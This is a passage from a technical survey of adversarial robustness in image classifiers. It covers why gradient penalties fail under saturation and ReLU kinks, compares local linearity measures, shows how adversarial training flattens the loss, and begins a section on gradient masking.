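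The second-order expansion is exact if the Hessian is taken at the right point. Ma and colleagues cite the mean value theorem, which implies that a twice-differentiable loss has such a point between x and x + δ. In this example, the point is about 55% of the way along the attack, where the margin is 3.46 and the curvature is about 650 times its value at x. Nobody knows the point in advance for a real network, so the theorem does not give a ready-made method, but it shows that the error comes from taking the Hessian at x.

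### Scaling the weights lowers the penalty

Multiplying the weights and bias of a linear classifier by a constant c > 0 multiplies m and Δ by c. This changes the loss and its derivatives but not the predictions or the decision boundary. The table starts from a classifier with m = 1 and Δ = 1.2, which an attacker can fool.

| Scale c | Margin m | Δ | Clean loss | Gradient penalty | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate | Worst-case loss |
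|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.049 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.004 | 2.13 |

Scaling the weights by ten cuts the gradient penalty from 0.32 to 0.0005 but raises the worst-case loss from 0.80 to 2.13. The distance to the decision boundary is m/Δ times the radius, or 0.83ε, in every row.

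For this one image, the sum of the loss and the penalty falls steadily once the scale c exceeds about 0.29, and it tends to zero as c grows. The true worst-case loss, log(1 + e^(0.2c)), rises with c. Above that scale, gradient descent on the penalised objective would therefore make the weights larger and increase the worst-case loss.

Real training has some protection against this. The loss on a misclassified image grows roughly in proportion to c, so errors on the training set discourage large weights, and weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights) discourages them directly. A large network that classifies every training image correctly loses the first protection. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) describes the same mechanism, in which growth in the weight norm makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish and PGD stops working.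 The paper counters this by adding a training term based on the cosine of an angle. A cosine cannot exceed one, so making the weights longer does not improve that term.

Ma and colleagues saw saturation when they trained a ten-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a penalty built from both the gradient and the Hessian at the clean image. The average probability of the predicted class on test images rose to 99.99%, compared with 98.11% after standard training and 70.33% after adversarial training. The network kept 89.24% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, but only 2.86% against PGD images made within the same radius on a separate, undefended network. Its true robust accuracy at that radius is therefore at most 2.86%. On average, only 1,043 of the 3,072 gradient entries were nonzero, compared with all 3,072 in the adversarially trained network.

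This result shows that a network can still make the penalty small by becoming confident, even when the penalty includes the Hessian at x. Ma and colleagues report no weight norms, so the result doesn't establish whether the confidence came from scaling up the weights. They address the problem by taking the derivatives at an already perturbed point.

### Near-zero losses in ordinary networks

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found saturation in conventionally trained networks, so it does not require a defence that goes wrong. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, attacked it with FGSM at 8/255, and compared the images on which the attack succeeded with those on which it failed.

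| Average over images | FGSM succeeded | FGSM failed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.0643 | 0.0011 |
| ℓ2 norm of the gradient | 2.07 | 0.034 |
| Margin | 7.20 | 18.73 |

The surviving images had much larger margins, so they may have been safer. They may also have survived because rounding errors corrupted their gradients. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of one rounds to exactly one, which with two classes happens at a margin of about 17. Many of the surviving images had a loss below 10⁻⁸, where such errors can corrupt the gradient.

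To find out which explanation was right, Lee and Chandrakasan changed the loss in the attack but not the network. One change divides all the scores by a constant T before computing the loss, which lowers the network's confidence without changing any prediction. The other replaces the correct label with the second most likely class, and the attack then moves the image to lower the loss on that class. FGSM with the ordinary loss left the network with 14.04% accuracy at 8/255. A second attack on the images still classified correctly reduced accuracy to 3.51% with T = 10 and to 3.08% with the second most likely class, so most of the images that withstood the first attack were in fact vulnerable.

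They also plotted the loss around one test image whose clean loss was zero. Steps along the sign of the image's own gradient did not raise the loss even at 16/255, twice the attack radius, but steps along the gradient for the second most likely class did.

The same correction worked on other architectures and data sets. The next table gives accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, before and after a retry against the second most likely class. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

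| Network and data | FGSM | FGSM with retry | PGD | PGD with retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 19.50% | 10.79% | 2.55% | 1.68% |
| Small network with batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 28.66% | 9.93% | 6.26% | 0.10% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 21.90% | 11.34% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Wide residual network, SVHN | 49.74% | 45.46% | 4.06% | 3.73% |
| Wide residual network, TinyImageNet | 19.78% | 3.36% | 2.02% | 0.40% |

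Retries can only lower accuracy, and the corrected attack has this advantage in the FGSM columns. The PGD comparison is fairer because Lee and Chandrakasan gave the ordinary attack as many random starts as the corrected one had attempts. The correction's effect on PGD is small in percentage points, partly because PGD already succeeds on nearly every image in these undefended networks.

Weight decay reduced the problem, as the scaling argument predicts. For the small network at 4/255, the correction lowered FGSM accuracy by 8.71 points without weight decay and by 4.48 points with it. A network four times as wide had a larger drop of 19.48 points. The problem also distorts comparisons between models. Under an ℓ2 PGD attack of radius 1, the widest version of the small network appeared 10.14 points more robust than the narrowest, but correcting for vanishing loss and for kinks reduced the difference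 to 0.41 points.

One result from the same experiments limits the scaling argument. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a wide residual network with a penalty on the input gradient. Applying all their corrections to attacks at 4/255 lowered its accuracy only from 24.93% to 23.18% under FGSM and from 12.80% to 12.79% under PGD. For the same network with a regulariser that instead limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix, the corrections lowered accuracy under FGSM from 31.50% to 9.86%. Inflating the weights can lower the gradient penalty, but the network trained with that penalty did not depend on it. The penalty had probably made the scores themselves flatter, as intended.

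### Why attacks on the margin avoid saturation

An attacker can avoid saturation by maximising the negative margin, called the Carlini–Wagner loss. Its input gradient is the difference between the gradients of two scores, with no probability factor.

The cross-entropy gradient is a weighted sum of the same kind of differences:

∇ℓ = Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ(∇zᵢ − ∇z_y)

Here z_y is the correct class's score, and each weight is the probability of a wrong class. All the weights tend to zero as the classifier becomes confident in the correct class. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) compares the cross-entropy and margin losses for targeted attacks, which aim at a chosen class. The margin's gradient with respect to the network's last-layer features is the difference between two weight vectors, so it stays constant. Progress on the cross-entropy loss, however, stalls once the margin reaches a certain size.

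This also explains why the retry against the second most likely class worked. The gradient of the loss for class s is Σᵢ pᵢ∇zᵢ − ∇z_s. When the correct class y has a probability near one, this is close to ∇z_y − ∇z_s. If s is the runner-up, that is the gradient of the margin, so lowering the loss for s is almost the same as lowering the margin.

In the linear example, the margin's gradient is w at every input, so the first-order estimate of the margin's worst value, m − Δ = −2, is exact. Scaling the weights changes the gradient's length but not its signs, and an ℓ∞ attack uses only the signs. The cross-entropy gradient also has the correct signs in this example until it rounds to zero. Because the gradient penalty depends on the gradient's size, saturation makes the penalty misleading well before it makes an attack fail.

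Croce and Hein tested the effect of scale on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They divided its scores by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss at a radius of 0.031, using 1,000 test images. With the original scores, nearly every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores alone gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness, without changing any predictions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) applied the same idea to a defence that weights training images according to their distance from the class boundary. Rescaling the scores while searching for adversarial images restored a usable gradient and got past the defence.

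The margin still depends on the scale of the scores, and Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. The ratio that AutoAttack maximises avoids this by dividing the negative margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest scores. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced the FAB attack, proves that rescaling does not affect FAB either, because it uses gradients of score differences.

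The choice of loss affects attack strength even on networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Across 43 of them, the best version of ordinary PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with the ratio loss. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than the ratio loss and never more than 5 points better, so the ratio loss is the safer choice. For ℓ2 robustness, the differences were small.

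### Kinks just outside the neighbourhood

Switching from cross-entropy to the margin removes the Gauss–Newton term and leaves only the network's own curvature, which in a ReLU network is zero at almost every input. The network bends only at kinks, where a unit switches between its flat and sloping parts. The Hessian does not exist at a kink, and Singla and colleagues leave these points out because they have measure zero, so a randomly chosen input has no chance of landing on one. But an attacker's path from x to x + δ can cross thousands of them.

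A single unit is enough to defeat every derivative at the data point. Suppose that the margin depends on one input coordinate as

m(x) = 1 − 200·max(0, x − 0.01)

and that the data point is x = 0, with a radius of 8/255 ≈ 0.0314. The margin is constant around zero, so its gradient, its Hessian and all its higher derivatives are zero there. Beyond x = 0.01 it falls with a slope of 200. It reaches zero at x = 0.015, which is less than half the radius, and about −3.3 at the edge of the ball. With the logistic loss, the clean loss is 0.31 and the worst-case loss is 3.31. The first- and second-order estimates both stay at 0.31.

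Unlike in the logistic example, using the Hessian at an intermediate point can't correct the estimate of the margin. The mean value theorem requires the function to be twice differentiable along the whole path, but the margin's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist.

FGSM fails on this example because the gradient at x = 0 gives it no direction. PGD with a uniformly random start succeeds only if it starts beyond the kink, which happens about 34% of the time. With ten random starts, it succeeds about 98% of the time. In an image with thousands of coordinates, a random start could miss many such regions at once, although a real network usually has some slope in other coordinates that the attack can follow.

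Kinks can also make the estimate too high, for example when a score stops falling partway to the attack radius. The Hessian of a ReLU network's loss at a point never has a negative eigenvalue, so adding a second-order term computed at that point can't lower the estimate to correct this error.

How much kinks matter depends on how many units switch within the radius. Lee and Chandrakasan counted the switches in the small CIFAR-10 network. An FGSM step at 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units and changed the selected input in 20.60% of the max-pooling units, which output the largest of several values. Larger steps switched more units.

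They then recomputed the attack's gradient with smooth substitutes for both kinds of unit, but still tested the resulting images on the original network. For the SVHN network in the table above, accuracy under FGSM at 4/255 fell from 49.74% to 39.69%. Under PGD it fell only from 4.06% to 3.79%, and for most networks the differences were around one point. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it uses the new slope after crossing a kink. The gradient penalty uses only the gradient at the data point, so its errors should resemble FGSM's more than PGD's. Using smooth activations instead of ReLU in the network itself gives the training procedure a nonzero Hessian.

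Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the Hessian of a ReLU network's scores is exactly zero, but describe this as a very local result. They therefore measure curvature by comparing the gradients at two points a distance h apart:

Hv ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hv) − ∇ℓ(x))/h

A finite difference of gradients with step h measures the average rate at which the slope changes over the distance h, including any jumps at kinks. Suppose a function's slope increases by 1 at each of many kinks spaced 0.001 apart. Its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, but a step of 0.01 crosses ten kinks and gives a curvature of 10/0.01 = 1,000, which is the useful value at the scale of the attack.

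In the single-kink example, any step shorter than 0.01 gives a curvature of zero. A step of 0.02 gives the margin a curvature of −200/0.02 = −10,000, and the quadratic model predicts a margin of −3.9 at the edge of the ball. A step equal to the radius leads to a prediction of −2.1. Neither prediction matches the true margin of −3.3, but both correctly indicate an adversarial example.

### How far to look, and at which quantity

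A finite step handles the kink, and a quantity that does not saturate, such as the margin, handles overconfidence. Both changes are needed. In the kink example, the margin's derivative at x is zero, so replacing the loss with the margin does not help. In the saturated example, a finite step on the cross-entropy loss works only if it goes far enough. Halfway to the edge of the ball, the margin is still 4 and the loss is 0.018, less than a hundredth of its worst value. If the weights are ten times larger again, the loss at that point is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, but the margin has still completed exactly half of its total drop, as it does at any scale.

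The step length must also match the perturbation radius. A much shorter step misses kinks that the attacker can reach, and a much longer one counts kinks that are out of reach. Ma and colleagues compare gradients a Euclidean distance of 0.01 apart, while the longest perturbation allowed at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is 1.74 long, or 174 times that distance. Their estimate could therefore miss much of the bending within the ball.

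If the penalty uses the margin instead of the loss, shrinking the weights lowers it. Multiplying the weights by 0.1 divides the margin's gradient by ten without making any image safer. Dividing the margin by the norm of its gradient cancels the scale and, for a linear classifier, gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. For a kinked network, this ratio can mislead when the gradient at the data point doesn't reflect how the margin changes nearby. In the single-kink example, that gradient is zero, so the ratio is infinite.

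Choosing the direction of the step is also difficult. A finite step in a random direction may miss a kink that lies across the attacker's path, and a step along the gradient is no more reliable if the gradient at x is zero or misleading. Finding the largest change within the ball requires a search like the one an attack performs, which uses some of the computation the gradient penalty was meant to save.

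## Local linearity, and how adversarial training increases it

A useful measure of local linearity has to extend as far as the attacker can reach, because derivatives at the data point cannot show whether the loss bends further out. Researchers have used three such measures: a Hessian computed from gradients a fixed distance apart, and two versions of the largest error of the linear approximation within the perturbation radius. By all three, adversarial training makes the loss much closer to linear near the data, provided the training attack takes enough steps.

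### Three measures at the scale of the attack

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace second derivatives with a finite-difference Hessian product, which is the change in the gradient over a step of length h, divided by h. Computing it along every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,073 gradient computations and gives a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. The sorted eigenvalues of this matrix are the image's curvature profile. If the loss is quadratic, the matrix equals the Hessian for any h. Otherwise, it depends on h and may not be symmetric.

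The other two measures are errors in the loss instead of rates of change. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define the local linearity measure as the largest absolute remainder within the radius:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

The quantity ω(ε) in Finlay and Oberman's safety condition has the same form without the absolute value, so it counts only errors that help an attacker, and its maximum runs over all inputs x as well as all perturbations:

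ω(ε) = max over x and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)]

Qin and colleagues evaluate γ on the cross-entropy loss, one image at a time, while Finlay and Oberman evaluate ω on the negative margin. Both quantities have the same units as the gradient term ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖*, so they are directly comparable to it.

On the quadratic model with an ℓ2 attacker, γ is ½ε² times the largest absolute eigenvalue of H, and the one-sided version is ½ε²M. They differ when the loss bends downwards more sharply than it bends upwards. In the earlier example with g = (1, 0), H = diag(−20, 0) and ε = 0.1, γ is 0.1 and the one-sided version is zero.

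γ is large for both kinds of loss where derivatives at the data point fail to predict the worst case. It is 3.0 in the single-kink example and 2.13 for the saturated linear classifier with a margin of 10.

Poschl's curvature rate (2025) is another candidate, though it doesn't include a perturbation radius. It is the exponential rate λ at which the norm of the nth input derivative grows with n. Poschl estimates it as the slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of the first few derivatives' norms, usually up to the fourth. The tests are small and use Two Moons, a toy dataset of points in a plane, and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. On clean Two Moons data, λ had no significant correlation with test error. On MNIST, the networks with the lowest λ were the least accurate because they had been trained on wrong labels.

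Another problem is that the definition, as printed, gives an infinite rate for every function whose Taylor series has a finite radius of convergence, including the logistic loss. For example, the nth derivative of 1/(1 − x) at zero is n!, and factorials outgrow any exponential. The paper's text correctly gives infinity for this function, but its formula −log R, with R = 1 for the radius of convergence, gives zero. When the rate is infinite, the fitted slope depends on how many derivatives the fit includes. On Two Moons, it rose from 1.39 with three derivatives to 1.82 with five.

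### What a small γ guarantees

Qin and colleagues use γ to bound how far an attack can move the loss. With R(x, δ) for the remainder, any allowed δ satisfies

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| = |δ·∇ℓ(x) + R(x, δ)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + |R(x, δ)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x)

The equality is the definition of the remainder. The triangle inequality then separates the two terms, and γ is at least as large as |R| everywhere in the ball. The proof needs a gradient at x but no second derivative, so it covers networks with kinks. Maximising over δ gives

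worst-case loss ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖* + γ(ε, x)

Qin and colleagues state this upper bound on the assumption that the attack does not lower the loss, but the bound holds without it.

For an ℓ∞ attacker, the FGSM step raises the linear estimate by the maximum, ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖*, so by the definition of γ the true loss at that point is at least ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖* − γ. FGSM therefore comes within 2γ of the worst-case loss. But FGSM is optimal for logistic regression even when γ is large, so its success is weak evidence of a linear loss.

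The other fact concerns the gradient. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the loss at x − δ is at least zero. The definition of γ also says that this loss is at most ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x) + γ. Together these give δ·∇ℓ(x) ≤ ℓ(x) + γ for every allowed δ, and therefore

ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖* ≤ ℓ(x) + γ(ε, x)

worst-case loss ≤ 2(ℓ(x) + γ(ε, x))

An image with a clean loss of 0.1 and a γ of 0.1 has a worst-case loss of at most 0.4. This is below log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the correct class keeps a probability above one half and no attack within the radius can change the prediction. The guarantee is weaker for less confident networks. An adversarially trained network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.70, close to the average that Ma and colleagues measured, has a clean loss of about 0.35. With the same γ, the limit is 0.9, which is above log 2, so an attack could succeed.

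These guarantees do not remove the main difficulty, because computing γ is itself a maximisation over the ball. On the quadratic model with no negative eigenvalues, γ for an ℓ∞ attacker equals ½ε²M, and finding M is NP-hard. Qin and colleagues estimate γ with 50 steps of PGD using the Adam optimiser. This search can underestimate γ but not overestimate it. An estimate of 10 therefore shows that the loss is far from linear, but with an estimate of 0.1, a larger remainder may still exist elsewhere in the ball. A bound on the worst-case loss that uses the estimate in place of γ is therefore not guaranteed to hold.

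Finlay and Oberman have the same problem with ω. They take the largest remainder in each of many batches of images and perturbations, fit an extreme value distribution to these maxima, and estimate ω from the fit. This estimate can be too low. For a network adversarially trained at 2/255, their condition implied an error rate of at most 16.02% under attacks of that radius, but actual attacks reached 16.80%. They attribute such failures to the difficulty of estimating ω.

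### Curvature before and after adversarial fine-tuning

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks trained normally on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and fine-tuned them on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. They generated the examples with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly linearises the classifier to find a small perturbation that changes the label. They fine-tuned the networks instead of adversarially training them from scratch to separate the effect of the adversarial examples from other changes during a full training run.

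They averaged the curvature profile over 100 random test images. Fine-tuning strongly reduced the eigenvalues on both data sets. In each profile only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large, as the Gauss–Newton formula predicts for a ReLU network with ten classes. Plots of the loss along a direction perpendicular to the decision boundary and a random direction show a strongly curved surface before fine-tuning and a nearly flat one afterwards.

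Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plot the curvature profiles without giving numerical eigenvalues or the value of the step h, so the size of the reduction is hard to state. The normalised curvatures that Srinivas and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100 suggest that curvature falls by a factor of about four relative to the gradient. The raw eigenvalues should fall by more, because the gradient shrinks too. Part of the fall in the eigenvalues may come from smaller differences between the scores.

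Fine-tuning also turned the gradient towards the top eigenvector, raising the average cosine between them from 0.43 to 0.90. If the Hessian has a single nonzero eigenvalue ν, an ℓ2 attacker who takes one step along the gradient gains ε‖g‖ plus ½ε²ν times the squared cosine. The squared cosine rises from 0.18 to 0.81, so the attacker gets about four fifths of the available second-order gain, up from about a fifth. Some of the improvement in simple attacks therefore comes from alignment, in addition to the lower curvature.

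The attack results match this picture. The table gives the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

| Attack | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

After fine-tuning, the gap between the network's accuracy under FGSM and under 20-step PGD shrank from 37.8 points to 4.1. The error rate under FGSM was 62% of the error rate under PGD before fine-tuning and 90% afterwards, counting images that the network gets wrong without any attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical because the fine-tuned network is more robust, yet easier to fool in the sense that a simple attack does almost as well as a complex one. They attribute the small gap directly to the lower curvature.

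A linear loss would produce a small gap, by the 2γ argument, but so can a curved loss whose gradient keeps pointing in the same direction, as in logistic regression. The higher cosine suggests that this partly explains the small gap. Accuracy is also a coarse measure of the loss, since it stays the same when an attack raises the loss further without changing any prediction. The profiles are therefore better evidence of flattening, and the attack results show that the flattening matters at a radius attackers use.

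### The remainder compared with the gradient

Finlay and Oberman report the remainder and the gradient for the same networks, which allows a more direct comparison. They trained ResNeXt-34 networks on CIFAR-10, either in the standard way or against a seven-step ℓ∞ attack, and estimated ω for ℓ2 radii of 0.5 and 1.0. The last two columns give ω as a share of the radius times the mean gradient norm.

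| Training | Mean ℓ2 gradient norm | ω(0.5) | ω(1.0) | Share of gradient term at 0.5 | Share at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.05 | 1.80 | 3.13 | 118% | 103% |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 25% | 51% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 10% | 15% |

For the margin, adversarial training at 8/255 made the gradient about 8 times smaller and ω(0.5) about 90 times smaller. The scale of the scores cannot explain the difference, because multiplying all the scores by a constant multiplies the margin, its gradient and its remainder by the same constant. (This is not quite exact here, because Finlay and Oberman use a smoothed maximum over the wrong classes.) The network's scores must have become closer to linear as well as less steep.

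If the loss were quadratic, doubling the radius would quadruple ω. ω quadrupled for the network trained at 2/255 but grew only 1.7 times for the standard network. A quadratic model fitted to the standard network at a radius of 0.5 would predict a remainder of 7.2 at 1.0, more than twice the estimated 3.13. Adversarial training may therefore make the quadratic model more accurate, as well as making its second-order term smaller.

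The shares combine an average gradient with a near-maximum remainder, so they overstate the remainder for a typical image. They can also understate the remainder an attacker could reach, because sampling may miss the worst perturbations. Both errors affect every row, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the individual values.

### How many attack steps the training needs

The comparisons so far have been between networks trained with and without adversarial examples, but Qin and colleagues varied the strength of the training attack. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 against PGD with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps and perturbations of up to 8/255, and estimated γ on the training images throughout training. They measured robust accuracy with a multi-targeted attack, which targets each wrong class in turn and succeeds if it raises any of their scores above the correct class's.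 The attack ran for 200 steps from each of 20 random starts.

| PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Order of magnitude of γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.42% | 0.0% | 10 |
| 2 | 83.67% | 0.0% | 10 |
| 4 | 87.70% | 45.91% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 87.20% | 46.03% | 0.1 |
| 16 | 86.78% | 46.14% | 0.1 |

A γ of 10 is very large on the scale of cross-entropy. The remainder is the change in loss minus the gradient term, so if it is 10, one of the two must be at least 5 in absolute value. A loss of 5 means the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.7%. At a γ of 0.1, an FGSM step reaches a loss within 0.2 of the highest in the ball.

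Increasing the training attack from two steps to four cuts γ by a factor of about a hundred and raises robust accuracy from zero to almost 46%. Going from 4 to 16 steps adds only 0.23 points. Training on adversarial examples is therefore not enough to make the loss linear. With a one- or two-step attack, the network can lower the loss at the points the attack reaches and keep it high elsewhere in the ball, which is a form of gradient masking. Clean accuracy does not reveal the problem, because the network trained with one step scores only about three points below the one trained with four.

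The results held on images outside the training set. In a separate comparison, Qin and colleagues estimated γ on the CIFAR-10 test images and found much higher values after training with a two-step attack than with a 20-step attack.

Even the networks trained against longer attacks were not fully linear. When Qin and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network against successively stronger attacks, its accuracy fell from 54.43% to 48.79%. They suggest that some gradient masking may remain, but the drop may also reflect the larger number of wrong classes that the strongest attack tries. Even when the loss is linear to within 0.1, a stronger attack can still push images near the decision boundary across it.

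In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tracked the linearity of the loss batch by batch during one-step (FGSM) training on CIFAR-10. Early on, the loss was roughly linear along the attack, and FGSM and PGD gave similar accuracies. The loss surface then quickly became highly distorted, and accuracy under PGD collapsed, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

Their measure, PertAlign, is the cosine between the input gradient that the attack uses for its step and the input gradient at the attacked image. Training against a one-step attack already requires backpropagation at both points, so PertAlign adds almost no computation. It began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. For a small step of size α in the direction v,

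1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2)·‖(Hv)⊥‖²/‖g‖²

where (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv perpendicular to the gradient g. PertAlign therefore ignores any change in the gradient's length. In a linear classifier with two classes the gradient always points along the weights, so PertAlign equals one even in the saturated example, where γ is 2.13. A drop in PertAlign is a useful alarm during training, but a value near one does not establish that the loss is linear. This matters most for adversarially trained networks, where the gradient already lies close to the direction of greatest curvature, so much of Hv runs parallel to it.

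Training with enough steps produces both a linear loss and robustness, while training with too few produces neither. The experiments do not establish whether linearity causes robustness or robustness causes linearity. Answering that requires training networks for flatness without adversarial examples, which is discussed in "Penalising or bounding curvature directly".

### Flatter decision boundaries

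A decision boundary is the surface on which two classes have equal scores. Scaling all the scores together does not change its shape, so its curvature can be used to test for flattening without the result depending on the network's confidence. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured this curvature in residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial examples.

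They report principal curvatures, which describe how a surface bends in each direction along it. A sphere of radius r has a curvature of 1/r in every direction, and a flat surface has zero. If F is the difference between two classes' scores, the principal curvatures of the boundary F = 0 are the eigenvalues of F's Hessian, restricted to directions along the boundary, divided by the length of F's gradient. This expression resembles the normalised curvature of Srinivas and colleagues, but it is evaluated on the boundary instead of at the image.

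For 50 correctly classified test images, Paiton and colleagues used an attack to search for the nearest boundary point and then for further boundary points in perpendicular directions. They compared the boundary's curvature there with its curvature between pairs of test images. Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places, and more so close to the images. The flattening was greater along the directions the attack had found than along random ones. An average over random directions would therefore understate the effect along the directions an attacker uses.

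The training method affected boundary curvature and distance far more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. The flattening of the boundary supports the earlier loss measurements and does not depend on the scale of the scores, but it comes from only 50 images, and boundary points may lie outside the benchmark radius. Paiton and colleagues argue that previous estimates of boundary curvature contained inaccuracies, and they derive their own formula to correct them. They leave a large-scale comparison across architectures, and networks with non-smooth units such as ReLU, to future work.

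### How far the flatness extends

The measurements use small samples of 50 images for boundary curvature, 100 for the curvature profiles and 1,000 for the gradient's alignment. Averages over these samples are probably stable, but robustness depends on the images with the largest remainders. If 1% of test images had an unusually curved loss, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 37% of the time.

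The profiles come from fine-tuned networks, which start from the weights of an ordinary network and might differ from networks that see adversarial examples from the beginning. This is less of a concern because γ and ω show the same flattening in networks that went through full adversarial training, so the direction of the effect does not depend on fine-tuning.

A more serious limit is that Qin and colleagues measured γ at 8/255, the radius they had used in training, and a loss can be flat within that radius and bend just beyond it. The estimates of ω show signs of this. The ℓ∞ perturbations allowed at 2/255 have an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43, compared with 1.74 at 8/255. For the network trained at 2/255, the remainder grew from a quarter of the gradient term at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 to half at 1.0. For the network trained at 8/255, it stayed at 15% or less. The comparison is approximate, because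 an ℓ2 perturbation can concentrate its whole length on a few pixels and an ℓ∞ perturbation cannot.

Flatness at a single point is even weaker evidence. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for flatness with respect to the weights of the layer that produces the scores. One factor in the formula is the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is each class's probability. Like the middle matrix of the Gauss–Newton term, this factor is close to zero whenever the network is very confident, even if it is wrong.

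Walter and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks tend to move images from sharp regions into much flatter ones, where the network is confidently wrong. In a two-class example, the curvature of the loss with respect to the margin is about 0.00005 at margins of 10 and −10, but 0.25 at zero. An attack that moves the margin from 10 to −10 raises the loss by 10, yet the loss looks flat at both ends. They conclude that flatness gives robustness only locally, and that robustness over a larger region would require the loss to curve sharply away from the data. Their results concern weights instead of inputs, but input-space Hessians measured at single points can mislead in the same way. A maximum over the whole ball, such as γ, does not have this weakness.

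Evidence on larger images is harder to interpret. Finlay and Oberman estimated ω for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet and found 0.017 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, against a gradient term of 0.56. By this estimate the network is nearly linear, since the remainder is 3% of the gradient term. But an ℓ∞ perturbation of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of about 6.1 on a 224 by 224 colour image, twelve times the radius they tested. If the remainder grew with the square of the radius, it would reach about 2.5 at that length, compared with a gradient term of 6.8. Finlay and Oberman did not train an ImageNet network against multi-step attacks because it would have taken too long, so they offer no comparison with adversarial training at this scale.

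The definitions of γ and ω also apply to language models when the attacker perturbs token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input inside the network. In that case x stands for the embeddings. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses adversarial training with perturbations limited to a radius in embedding space. Its theory concerns simplified models that map each input linearly to an embedding and learn from examples in their prompt. Values of γ and ω would be harder to compare between language models than between image models, because pixels run from 0 to 1, while the scale of embeddings differs between language models. A γ of 0.1 at a given radius could therefore describe a large perturbation for one model and a negligible one for another.

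## Gradient masking: small gradients with adversarial examples nearby

When Qin and colleagues trained networks against one- and two-step attacks, the networks classified clean images well but had no robust accuracy. This failure is called gradient masking. It occurs for a given image and perturbation radius when some perturbation within the radius changes the prediction, but an attack that follows the classifier's input gradient does not find one, even with enough steps and restarts to converge.

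A robust classifier meets only the second condition, because there are no adversarial examples nearby for the attack to find. A weak evaluation resembles masking, but the gradient does lead to an adversarial example, and the attack fails to reach it because it takes too few steps, uses a bad step size or contains a bug. Running the same attack properly finds the example, whereas a masked classifier can resist even a well-run attack until the attacker gets a search direction from another source.

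Gradient masking has no sharp boundary. A saturated network masks the gradient of the cross-entropy loss but not the gradient of the margin, so an attacker can undo the masking by changing one line of code. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and looks for ways to measure it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) defines masking as a local gradient that does not usefully align with the direction to the nearest adversarial examples. This definition covers large gradients that point the wrong way as well as vanishing ones.

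### From missing gradients to obfuscated ones

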